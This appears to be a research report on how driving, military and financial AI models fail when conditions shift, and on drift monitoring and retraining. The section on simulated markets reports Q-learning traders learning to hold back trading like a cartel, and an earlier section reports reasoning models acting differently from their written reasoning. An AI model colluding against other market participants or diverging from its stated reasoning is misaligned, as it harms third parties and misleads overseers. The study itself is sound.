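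Night and rain are common, so developers can collect examples of them. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested events that developers seldom record, using 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same road, traffic and starting points. One contains an event from CARLA's standard scenarios, such as a pedestrian crossing, and the other contains a variation, such as an animal crossing. In tests across two image collections, the effects of weather, country and camera are hard to separate. Pairing the routes avoids this problem.

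The table shows how often each of seven research systems drove the routes successfully. Lidar is a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

| System | Input | Standard event | Changed event | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera, with a vision-language model | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
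| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| Orion | Six cameras, with a language model | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |

The average loss is 22.8 per cent. Gerstenecker and colleagues also tested a driver made of hand-written rules. Its success rate fell only from 97.0 to 95.3 per cent, which shows that a car can drive the changed routes. The result is not evidence that rules generalise better, because the team had extended the rules to cover the new events.

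Some failures were total, which the averages don't show. The four strongest systems' scores, which combine success with driving quality, fell from around 100 to zero when a wall blocked the road. The wall was usually printed with a photograph of a road. When pedestrians walked along the lane, SimLingo collided in 87 per cent of cases, and its language output often mentioned a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

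In simulated roadworks, PlanT 2.0 scored 100 on the standard layout but zero after researchers removed the cones, even though the large warning sign remained and the simulator supplied the exact position of every object. TransFuser++ fell from 33 to zero when they removed the main sign instead. Both systems seem to have learned to change lanes at a particular marker rather than to avoid whatever blocks the lane.

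The four systems did much better when they only had to slow down for something unfamiliar ahead, losing 7.2 per cent on average. However, they often kept driving when they should have stopped and waited, which is the basic fallback for a car.

Some developers hope that models that write out their reasoning before acting will handle rare events better. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested such models on a new dataset of rare driving scenes. The models often took a different action from the one in their written reasoning, so an engineer cannot treat sensible reasoning as evidence of sensible driving.

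### Target recognition

There is much less public evidence on military systems, and most of it comes from officials and journalists. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target recogniser. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed it at an angle. The testers then had it look for several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above. After the switch, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported about 90 per cent confidence.

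The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it is impossible to tell from this account which change made the program perform worse. The account also omits how many images the testers used and whether the program's errors were mostly missed missiles or false alarms. Simpson's remarks are useful as history, but they are nearly five years old and concern one experimental program.

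The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video and later extended it to satellite images. The Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, reports that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven does so about 60 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent in snow. Air Force Times attributes almost the same figures to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report, but applies them to objects and bad weather in general rather than to tanks and snow. The figures may therefore come from a narrower test than some accounts suggest.

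Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and the author of a book on Maven, gave further figures in an interview with The Wire China. Algorithms that had become good enough in the desert dropped to 30 per cent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, they failed to recognise objects in snow and could not distinguish intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off. Detection scores there fell to between 10 and 30 per cent, and began to recover after engineers gathered new satellite images and retrained the models. Without the test images or the scoring rules, outsiders can't tell whether the figures from the Philippines and Ukraine are comparable, but performance fell in both places, as it did in the driving tests.

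The newest public results concern ships. Since 2023, the US military has collected images of Chinese vessels to train its algorithms. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said these algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but that automatic target recognition on board drones "has not been successful". She told The Wire China that on a boat with one camera, a single drop of sea spray can interfere with tracking.

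*Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) is more optimistic. Pierson, a former analysis director at the US agency that interprets satellite imagery, considers computer vision mature and blames institutions for its slow adoption. But she accepts that models trained on static data can quickly become obsolete for telling a T-72 tank from a T-90, because enemies modify their equipment and find new camouflage. She adds that approval procedures keep models fixed and that secrecy rules often keep developers from the images they need for retraining. If the Maven figures are roughly right, these models are mature only in conditions close to their training data.

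Measurements of the effect of camouflage are especially scarce. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged, but this is a front-line estimate, not the result of a controlled test.

### Do larger models lose less?

One hopeful claim is that models lose less performance under shift as they grow and as developers train them on broader data. Mallak and Maalouf provide some of the best recent evidence for it. In part of their study, the driving network received features (numerical descriptions of each part of the image) instead of raw images. The features came from DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2, large vision models that other developers had trained on broad image collections. Average success under shift rose from 57.2 per cent with raw images to 84.0 per cent with DINO, 86.4 with CLIP and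 88.5 with BLIP-2. When three factors changed at once, the networks with these features stayed above 85 per cent, and all the others fell below 50.

The most accurate version, BLIP-2, is too slow to drive with. It takes about 2.4 seconds per decision, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 33 metres in that time. DINO takes about 40 milliseconds and provides most of the gain.

The conditions in these tests were probably not new to the large models, because collections of internet images contain plenty of snow, darkness and city streets. That hardly matters to a carmaker that needs a car to work at night, but it makes the tests less useful for predicting how a model will handle the next change, which may not be in any collection.

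*Fail2Drive* tests this more directly, but imperfectly. Gerstenecker and colleagues permit pretrained models and acknowledge that tracing all the data these models have already processed is impractical, so they included events unlikely to appear in real driving data. The performance of SimLingo, which builds on a pretrained vision-language model, fell more on the changed routes than that of TransFuser++. Orion, which includes a large language model, had the smallest drop of the seven, but it started from only 52.0 per cent and still succeeded less often than SimLingo on the changed routes. These systems also differ in their sensors and design, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

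More varied training data helps even without a larger model. When Mallak and Maalouf trained on several environments instead of one, the success rate in unfamiliar urban conditions rose from 60.6 to 70.1 per cent. They also found that targeted training on hard conditions could substitute for more data. Broad training therefore probably reduces the losses from common changes such as nightfall, but the evidence that it helps with rare events is weak.

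Armed forces can expect less benefit than carmakers. Defense One points out that pictures of pedestrians and streetlights are much easier to get than pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles. An enemy also has good reason to keep images of its newest equipment out of public collections.

### Gradual or sudden failure

Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, tested five standard image-recognition networks on damaged photographs without retraining them. He applied ten kinds of damage, including blur, noise and darkening, to 1,000 photographs at ten strengths each. Accuracy mostly declined gradually, though faster for some kinds of damage than for others. Many small blocked patches, which resemble falling snow, reduced accuracy more than one large patch that covered the same area. Lohn disputed the description of AI systems as brittle, a term engineers often use to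 mean that the systems work well within certain limits and fail abruptly beyond them.

Lohn also argued that an AI system's performance sometimes declines no faster than a human's. He did not test people on his photographs, and relied partly on published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser. With Indian-accented English, the system got 22.9 per cent of words wrong and human transcribers 22.2 per cent. With background noise, however, the system deteriorated faster than people did. Its error rate rose about sevenfold, from 3.1 per cent on clearly read newspaper text to 21.6 per cent in recordings with real background noise, while the human rate little more than doubled, from 5.0 to 11.8 per cent.

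A smooth average can also hide abrupt failures. If each of 1,000 photographs flips from right to wrong at a different level of blur, average accuracy declines gradually. A car deals with one scene at a time, so it is exposed to the sudden failures. Performance can decline gradually only if conditions change by degrees, as fog does. Traffic cones are either present or absent, and removing them took PlanT 2.0 straight from 100 to zero.

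In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers tested driving policies trained by trial and error while making CARLA's weather and lighting harder in three steps. Most policies got steadily worse, as Lohn would expect. Two of them lost a substantial part of their performance at the easiest step and nearly all of it at the hardest.

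Lohn's other main conclusion is that the best image classifiers of 2020 made more than one error per hundred images even in ideal conditions. If every error counted as a failure, a system that processes ten images a second would need to be 99.999997 per cent accurate to fail only once in a thousand hours, one of the lowest reliability levels in aviation.

### From a test score to a risk

A laboratory test gives a model's accuracy in conditions that the tester chose. Accuracy in use also depends on how often each condition occurs:

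$$\text{accuracy in use} = \sum_c P(c)\,a(c)$$

Here $a(c)$ is the accuracy in condition $c$ and $P(c)$ is the share of inputs from that condition. Suppose Maven identifies 60 per cent of tanks in ordinary conditions and 30 per cent in snow. If a tenth of the images show snow, its overall accuracy is 57 per cent, and if half of them do, it is 45 per cent. If the enemy moves its tanks only when it snows, accuracy is 30 per cent. Testers can measure $a(c)$ in the laboratory, but someone has to estimate $P(c)$ from conditions on the roads or the battlefield. Lohn considers estimating $P(c)$ one of the central problems in testing AI. Events such as a completely blocked road may be too rare to count reliably.

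A score for one component is also a poor guide to how the whole system behaves. On one *Fail2Drive* route, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to continue at full speed, and the run ended in a collision. On another, it misjudged the angle of a badly parked car but drove around it safely. A test of the detector alone would have passed the first run and failed the second. Commercial cars may have separate emergency braking or remote staff to catch such errors, but the *Fail2Drive* results don't show how well these backups work.

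*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) came closer to testing a complete vehicle. It tested driving software on its own, then together with its hardware, and finally in a real car, in conditions that included mud on the windscreen, raindrops and sun glare. The study involved more than 740 test runs and over 48 hours of real driving, but each model drove the full route only three times in each condition. By the same reasoning as for test miles, three runs without a failure rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a failure rate above 63 per cent per run. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 per cent would take about 300 runs without a failure in every condition.

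## Tests of financial models on later data and in simulated markets

In an out-of-time test, the tester trains a model on records up to a certain date, freezes it and scores it on later records. This exposes the model to changes that really happened, whereas laboratory tests cover only the changes a tester thinks of trying. Finance has plenty of dated records for such tests. The later records also contain the correct answers, so the test covers concept drift, which laboratory tests mostly leave out.

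### Why random splits flatter a model

Many developers split their records at random instead, for example into 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing. Loans from April 2020 then appear in both sets, so the test doesn't show how the model would perform in a lockdown it had not been trained on. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) demonstrates the problem with a ship's fuel records. Ten random splits gave nearly identical scores. But when the researchers split the same records by date, the tree-based models did far worse on the test data than on the training data, and the ranking of the two families of models reversed. A developer who relied on the random splits would have overestimated the tree-based models and probably chosen one of them.

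The effect of random splitting on scores varies, so no fixed correction can turn a random-split score into a forecast of performance on later data. On company financial data, *ERP-RiskBench* (2026) found that random splitting raised scores by 0.08 to 0.12, on a scale from -1 to 1, compared with a split by time and group. On advertising clicks, *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) found that the advantage of the random split changed from day to day and was sometimes negative.

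Splitting data by date can also leak information between the training and test sets. In the mortgage data that *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026) examined, 75 per cent of loans had entries both before and after the split date, so a model could do well by recognising individual loans. Such a test may be acceptable if a bank will use the model on existing customers, but it gives little evidence of how the model will perform on new ones.

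### Loans, fraud and prediction markets

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, used about 1.35 million loans issued between June 2007 and December 2018. They trained a model on the loans issued before 2010 to predict default from ten facts, such as income, credit score and loan amount. They then tested the model, without retraining it, on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. They used AUC to measure how well it ranked borrowers by risk. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

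The fixed model's AUC averaged 0.608 and declined gradually after 2012. A model retrained every year on the previous three years' loans averaged 0.661. Out of 100 pairs of borrowers with different loan outcomes, the fixed model would rank about 61 correctly and the retrained one about 66.

The fixed model's age may not explain the whole gap. Rahman and Tabassum don't report how many loans the lender issued before 2010, but the records begin only in mid-2007, so the fixed model probably had far fewer training examples than the later retrained ones. A fairer comparison would train all the models on the same number of loans.

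They also tried recalibration, which leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only how its scores are converted into probabilities. Recalibrating every year cut the average error of the probabilities from 3.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the AUC stayed at 0.608. Recalibration can help when defaults become more common among all kinds of borrower, but not when the model ranks the wrong borrowers as risky.

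AUC is less informative for fraud, where a model can rank well and still raise mostly false alarms. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, therefore used the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of flagged transactions that are fraudulent, with recall, the share of frauds that the model flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

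A model scores 0.5 if it catches half of all frauds and half of its alarms are correct. A model that flags nothing scores zero, even though it classifies about 96 per cent of transactions correctly when 4 per cent are fraudulent.

Ozechi trained a detector on the earliest 60 per cent of about 590,000 transactions and divided the rest by date into four equal windows. The detector, an isolation forest, flags transactions that are easy to separate from the others and does not use fraud labels. Its F1 score fell from 0.27 in the first window to 0.20 in the fourth.

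Ozechi's other results cast doubt on the obvious explanation for this, that the model had gone out of date. He trained a new detector on each window and tested it on all four. Every detector, including the one trained on the fourth window, scored lower on the fourth window than on the first. The best retrained detector scored 0.30 on the first window and 0.22 on the fourth. Retraining therefore helped a little, but the later frauds seem to have been harder for this kind of detector to find, even when its training data was recent.

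Part of the decline also comes from fraud becoming rarer. The fraud rate fell from 4.32 per cent in the first window to 3.75 per cent in the fourth, which makes a larger share of alarms false. If precision and recall both started at 0.27, this alone would reduce the F1 score from 0.27 to about 0.255, which is roughly a fifth of the fall. Ozechi also trained a random forest using fraud labels from the same early period. Its AUC showed no statistically significant drop in any window, so a fixed model does not necessarily decline when its inputs change.

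The largest drop in performance was on Polymarket, a site where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. In *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) used the wording and terms of about 800,000 contracts to predict whether each would attract at least $1,000 of trading, not whether the event would happen. The AUC was 0.940 when they trained and tested on contracts from the same period, even with related contracts kept in the same set to prevent leakage. It fell to 0.577 when they trained on contracts up to the last quarter of 2025 and tested on later ones.

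In 2026 the platform filled with contracts that followed a few repeated templates, such as bets on a cryptocurrency's price over 15 minutes. About 77 per cent of the test contracts used a form of question absent from the training data. On familiar forms, the AUC was still 0.778.

Mahrous and Di Pietro then refitted one part of the model at a time on recent data. The old model explained about 1 per cent of the variation in trading volume. Refitting the part that turns text into features raised this to 25 per cent, while refitting the link between features and volume raised it to 77 per cent. Most of the loss therefore came from concept drift, meaning that similar contracts now attracted different amounts of trading. When they moved the training cutoff one quarter later to include the new contracts, the AUC was 0.906.

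Over nine years, the fixed loan model's AUC averaged only 0.05 below that of a model retrained every year. The Polymarket model's AUC fell by 0.36 within months. A bank that schedules reviews by a model's age could easily miss such a rapid drop.

### Why the right answers come late

In all these tests, researchers already know which loans defaulted. A lender using the model has to wait to find out, because many lenders record a default only when a borrower is 90 days behind, and most borrowers who default make some payments first.

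Suppose a lender issues 1,000 loans a month. Normally 10 per cent of them default, at an even rate over two years. A recession raises the true rate for new loans to 20 per cent, but the fixed model still predicts 10 per cent. After six months, the lender has issued 6,000 loans with an average age of three months, and only about 2.5 per cent of them have defaulted. A manager who compares this with the usual 10 per cent will think the new loans are unusually good. The manager can see the problem only by comparing them with earlier loans at the same age, of which 1.25 per cent had defaulted. By then, the lender has made loans that will produce about 600 extra defaults.

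Rahman and Tabassum assumed that the lender knew the outcomes of one year's loans before the next year began. Their references indicate that the lender was Lending Club, whose loans ran for three or five years. To score loans from 2015, they trained on the outcomes of loans issued from 2012 to 2014, many of which were still running at the start of 2015. A real lender would have had to use older loans, so it would probably gain less from retraining than their figures suggest. They list the assumption among the study's limitations.

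*CredWise* (2026), which also uses Lending Club data, reports a default rate of 19.7 per cent for loans from 2007 to 2016, 23.1 per cent for 2017 and 15.8 per cent for 2018. The drop in 2018 may not be real. The number of loans also fell, from 169,300 in 2017 to 56,311 in 2018, probably because the records include only loans that had already ended. If so, the 2018 figure covers only borrowers who repaid or defaulted early.

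A lender doesn't find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and both loan studies cover only people who received a loan. If a recession changes who applies, an out-of-time test on past borrowers may not detect the model's errors about the new applicants.

Fraud is usually discovered sooner than default, but Shah and Burghardt (2026) note in *NOMADD* that discovery can still take weeks, so a model may be out of date before anyone can retrain it. They propose measuring how a model's parameters changed over past periods and projecting the trend forward, which requires no new labels. On 18 datasets, mostly from outside finance, this improved a standard tree-based model on 13 and made it worse on 2. The gains were largest on artificial data that changed on a fixed schedule, which recessions don't follow.

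### Language models that trade

A large language model is also a fixed model, and its training data end at a known date, the knowledge cutoff. A developer can turn it into a trading agent by sending it current prices and news and asking it for buy and sell orders. Developers backtest the agent by running it on past years to see how it performs in different markets, but the model's training text describes what happened in those years.

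*StockBench* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, without a search function, correctly described the course of Apple's share price in 2021. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a model's knowledge of past prices more carefully by asking GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. The model got the direction right 75 per cent of the time, while always giving the more common answer would have been right 53 per cent of the time. The rank correlation between its answers and the real movements was 0.69 for these periods and 0.25 for periods after its cutoff, the latter too small to distinguish from zero.

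*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and Chen, 2026) explains that restricting a trading agent to documents from before each trade controls what the agent receives during the test, but not what the model has already learned in training.

*Profit Mirage* (2025) compared five trading agents, all using GPT-4o, before and after the model's training cutoff of October 2023. All five did much worse in the second half of 2024 than in the second and third quarters of 2021. The Sharpe ratio of one agent, TradingAgents, which measures return relative to risk, fell by 56 per cent. *Profit Mirage* attributes the drop to leakage, but an ageing model could produce the same drop, because the 2024 test also came later than the training data. Wang's questions are better evidence of leakage because they involve no trading.

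News data can also leak later information into a backtest. Many backtests match headlines to prices by date, so a headline published at 4:05 pm is paired with the 4:00 pm closing price. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a stock after good company news and bets against it after bad news. With headlines matched by date, the rule earned 0.32 per cent per trade. When Wang used the exact publication times and traded at the next morning's opening price, it lost 0.07 per cent per trade. In the date-matched test, trades on the 178 headlines published after the market closed earned 1.03 per cent per trade, while the other trades lost money overall.

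Wang then built a backtest that releases each headline only after its publication time and used it to test six models on 56 large American stocks. In the runs below, Wang also disguised company names and dates. The table shows average returns, with an index fund and a simple rule for comparison.

| Trader | January to November 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | -3.7% | +0.9% |
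| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | -8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | -5.3% | +16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | -0.6% | -1.6% | +10.6% |
| Fund tracking the S&P 500 | +12.1% | -18.6% | +17.2% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | -5.9% | +67.4% |

The agents lost less than the index fund in 2022 mainly because they kept about half their money in cash. They timed their reaction to the 2020 crash badly. On average, they had 69 per cent of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14 per cent at its low in March and only 42 per cent at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

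Wang also calculated each run's alpha, the return left after subtracting what the portfolio would have earned from its exposure to the market and to common investment styles. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, but this is weak evidence about any one run, because an alpha estimated from one year of trading has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The average over all runs is more informative, at -2.3 per cent a year with a 95 per cent interval from -4.7 to 0.1. Removing the headlines, or swapping them with another company's, made no measurable difference to returns. Wang tested small and mid-size models, so the results may not apply to the largest ones.

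*TradingMoE* (2026) reports a better result. Its agent used a model released in March 2026 and traded with imaginary money at live prices from April to June, which rules out leakage. It consistently beat the systems it was compared with. But three months is short. Based on Wang's estimate of the uncertainty over a year, an annual return calculated from one quarter would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points. A longer live trial can't be sped up, and nobody can repeat it over the same days with a newer model.

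### Herding and collusion in simulated markets

A trading model that loses money mostly harms its owner, but many similar models might harm the whole market. According to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026), Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden is concerned that AI agents could all respond in the same way to the same signal. If 100 traders each independently make a certain error 10 per cent of the time, the chance that most of them make it at once is practically zero. If they all use the same fixed model and receive the same input, that chance can be as high as 10 per cent. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that share training data.

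In the US Federal Reserve staff paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested a narrower kind of herding, in which traders ignore their own information and copy others. They repeated a 2009 experiment with language models in place of 32 finance professionals. Each trader received a private clue about an asset's value and could also see earlier trades. The language models followed their own clue in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. The models disregarded their clue because of others' trades in at most 9 per cent of decisions, compared with about 20 per cent for the professionals.

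The models' behaviour depended on details that should not matter. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, the models made very few rational decisions, although the instructions explained the colours. When they told the models how to maximise profit, the models did sometimes follow other traders when that was the profitable choice. The experiment used models from 2025 or earlier. It also doesn't test Breeden's concern, because traders who all act on the same news may make the same trades without copying anyone.

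Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, published by the European Central Bank, simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a fund. If enough of them withdraw, the fund fails and those who stayed get nothing. Some of the investors used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error. All the Q-learning investors withdrew, even when the fund was sound. During training, staying had sometimes lost them everything, while withdrawing always brought a small payment. After each failure, the algorithm lowered its estimate of the value of staying. Once it no longer chose to stay, it got no new results to correct the estimate, which was too low.

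The language models never withdrew from a sound fund. When the fund would survive only if most investors stayed, identical models with identical instructions made different choices. But when Anand and colleagues gave each model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, the models' choices became more alike.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that Q-learning traders can learn to act like a cartel. In their simulated market, several traders have information about an asset's true value. If they all trade heavily, the price soon reflects that information and their profits shrink, so each earns more when they all hold back. The algorithms learned to hold back without communicating or being instructed to cooperate.

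The algorithms held back from heavy trading for two reasons. When few random trades disturbed the price, they could tell from the price that a rival had traded too heavily, and they responded by trading heavily themselves, which made cheating unprofitable. In other conditions, they held back because of a flaw in learning. An algorithm that had lost money on a few heavy trades through bad luck stopped trying them, even though those trades would have been profitable on average. A similar bias harmed investors in the fund experiment, but here it increased the traders' profits at the expense of everyone trading with them.

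Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement and that these algorithms have none. That distinction matters in court, but other investors get worse prices with or without an agreement. Freezing the algorithms would probably not help. Yang (2025) notes in the discussion slides *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that the Wharton study examines the algorithms' behaviour after learning has settled, so a frozen copy would keep holding back in its trading.

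These simulations show that herding and collusion can arise without anyone intending them, but not how likely either is in a real market. The simulated traders repeat the same simple game many times, which gives Q-learning time to settle on a strategy. In a real market, the rules, participants and news change before an algorithm could repeat one situation so often, and newcomers can profit from information that the others hold back. Hansen and Lee state that they did not attempt to model a realistic market. Using language models as stand-ins for human traders doesn't make a simulation much more realistic, because *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that they don't reproduce the large price bubbles that people create. Proving collusion in a real market would also require records of which algorithm placed each order, since a trader who holds back to protect a cartel's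 profits looks much like a cautious one.

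## Experiments on detection, updating and human takeover

A developer who expects conditions to change can add a monitor that recognises unfamiliar inputs, update the model, or arrange for a person to take over. Updates and human takeover often depend on the monitor, because engineers need a reason to retrain and a driver needs a warning. Some experiments give encouraging results, but many assume that correct answers are available immediately or that an expert reacts instantly.

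### Scoring unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising during use that an input is unlike the training data. A monitor scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The simplest score uses the model's confidence, so an image counts as unfamiliar if the model gives its most likely label a probability of only 40 per cent. This misses confident mistakes, such as those made by the Air Force's experimental target recogniser. Another common score measures how far the model's internal description of an input is from those of the nearest training examples. A snow-covered street may be far from every street in the training data even if the model labels it confidently.

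Developers usually set the threshold using familiar data that they kept out of training. If 5 per cent of familiar images score above it, the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent. Estimating the detection rate is harder because it requires examples of unfamiliar inputs, and developers have to guess what those will be.

A driving system can also compare its predictions with what happens next. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, tested a method called SAGE, in which several small models predict the next traffic situation. They also estimate the chance $\hat{c}$ of a collision or other violation and the uncertainty $\hat{\sigma}$ of their predictions. SAGE combines these into a risk score, which Hu and colleagues call fear:

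$$F = \beta\,\hat{c} + (1-\beta)\,\hat{\sigma}$$

An expert takes over when the risk score $F$ exceeds a threshold, which falls when recent predictions have been poor. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5, the chance of a violation is 0.3 and the uncertainty is 0.5, so $F$ is 0.40. The car keeps control on a familiar road where the threshold is 0.60, but the expert takes over on an unfamiliar road where the threshold has dropped to 0.36.

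The uncertainty term averages the margins that the small models attach to their own predictions, so it stays low if all of them are confidently wrong. It doesn't measure how much the models disagree. Poor predictions lower the threshold, but only after the unexpected event has begun. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the risk score may be unreliable when sensors fail or the scene is highly unusual.

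### Testing for drift

A drift test compares a group of recent inputs with a reference group, usually from the training data. The widely used Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes one feature at a time and finds the largest gap between two cumulative shares:

$$D = \max_x \left| G_{ref}(x) - G_{recent}(x) \right|$$

Here $G(x)$ is the share of cases with a value of $x$ or less. If 30 per cent of a lender's past applicants earned under £25,000 and 42 per cent of recent ones do, and the gap is no larger at any other income, $D$ is 0.12. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the test raises an alarm at the usual 5 per cent significance level when $D$ exceeds about 0.06. The limit rises to about 0.19 with 100 applicants in each group, so the test misses the same change. It falls to about 0.002 with a million in each, so the test detects changes too small to matter.

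A statistically significant change in the inputs may also do the model no harm. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, examined 590,000 card transactions, probably the same ones Ozechi used. By the midpoint, 190 of the 428 features had shifted, at a significance level where chance alone would produce fewer than one such result. Yet the model's performance did not consistently decline.

An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. Hodge and colleagues mention software that mixes up Celsius and Fahrenheit, which shifts the inputs just as a change of climate would. Retraining in that case would adapt the model to a bug that engineers should fix. Hodge and colleagues recommend deciding before release how to respond to an alarm, starting with what the system should do immediately.

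### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when novel inputs are rare. Suppose one camera frame in 1,000 is novel, and the detector flags 95 per cent of novel frames and 5 per cent of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 frames, 100 are novel and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar frames. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

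$$\frac{95}{95 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.9\%$$

At ten frames a second, this car would have about 1,800 false alarms an hour. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to below 0.1 per cent for half of its alarms to be real. Requiring several alarms in a row has limited benefit, because consecutive frames look alike and a harmless shadow can trigger an alarm in each one.

The same detector works much better during a lasting change. If the car drives into a snowstorm and half the frames are novel, 95 per cent of the alarms are real. A fleet operator can therefore use the detector to notice that a city has become unfamiliar, even if it is almost useless for picking out one strange object on an ordinary day.

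The consequences of a false alarm depend on the fallback. A lender can send a flagged application to a member of staff, which takes a few minutes. A car that brakes for every flagged frame endangers the traffic behind it. In air defence, an operator who holds fire after a false alarm may let a real missile through.

### When the inputs look normal

Concept drift can occur without a change in the inputs. In an example from Maharana and colleagues, the same road surface features indicate safety when the road is dry and danger when it is wet.

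Monitoring inputs alone cannot detect a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers if the input distribution $P(x)$ stays the same. Any score calculated from $x$ then has the same distribution as before, so alarms continue at the ordinary false-alarm rate. A fixed model also gives the same mix of outputs, so monitoring its predictions fails too. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, explains that engineers often monitor changes in inputs and predictions because they lack correct answers during use.

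Dasari's experiments with artificial data show how badly a frozen model can fail. He kept the distribution of all ten input features the same and changed only the rule that produced the correct answers. In his calibration runs, the model was wrong about 24 per cent of the time before the change. After a sudden change of rule, a frozen model was wrong 51 per cent of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin.

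A monitor that tracks the model's errors can detect concept drift, but only once the correct answers arrive.

### When to retrain

Engineers can retrain a model on a schedule or when an alarm goes off. Dasari compared these policies in 3,933 simulated runs, which also covered network traffic and loans. Each policy could retrain only a limited number of times. Training and release took time, during which the old model stayed in service. In the artificial data, each run had 10,000 cases, the rule changed halfway through, and the limit was 5, 10 or 20 retrainings.

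One alarm went off when the error rate over the last 200 cases exceeded 27 per cent. The other was ADWIN, a drift detector that compares older and newer stretches of the model's errors. The table gives the accuracy of frozen models after the change began, averaged over all budgets and delays.

| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Rule switches back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on a schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
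| Retrain when errors exceed 27% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Retrain when ADWIN detects drift | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule did better than the alarms for sudden and gradual changes. When the rule switched back and forth every 1,000 cases, the alarms did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The error alarm failed because it used up its retraining budget too early. With an error rate of 23.8 per cent, the average over 200 cases varies by about 3 percentage points through chance. The limit of 27 per cent is only about that far above normal, so roughly one 200-case window in seven would exceed it without any drift. When retraining was quick, the policy used an average of 11.7 retrainings before the change and none afterwards. A slow release process blocked many of the false triggers and raised accuracy from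 49.3 to 71.7 per cent after a sudden change.

ADWIN had the opposite problem. In a simple version of its test, with Dasari's settings and two stretches of 250 cases, the error rates must differ by about 17 percentage points before the detector reports drift. If errors rise steadily by 26 points over 1,000 cases, neighbouring stretches differ by only 6.5 points, so the model gets much worse without triggering an alarm. On fraud data, where errors were erratic because fraud was rare, ADWIN instead used its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings.

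When retraining took 520 steps but was scheduled every 500, every second retraining was skipped because the previous one was still under way. Similarly, a bank that plans monthly updates but needs five weeks to test each one would update only every two months.

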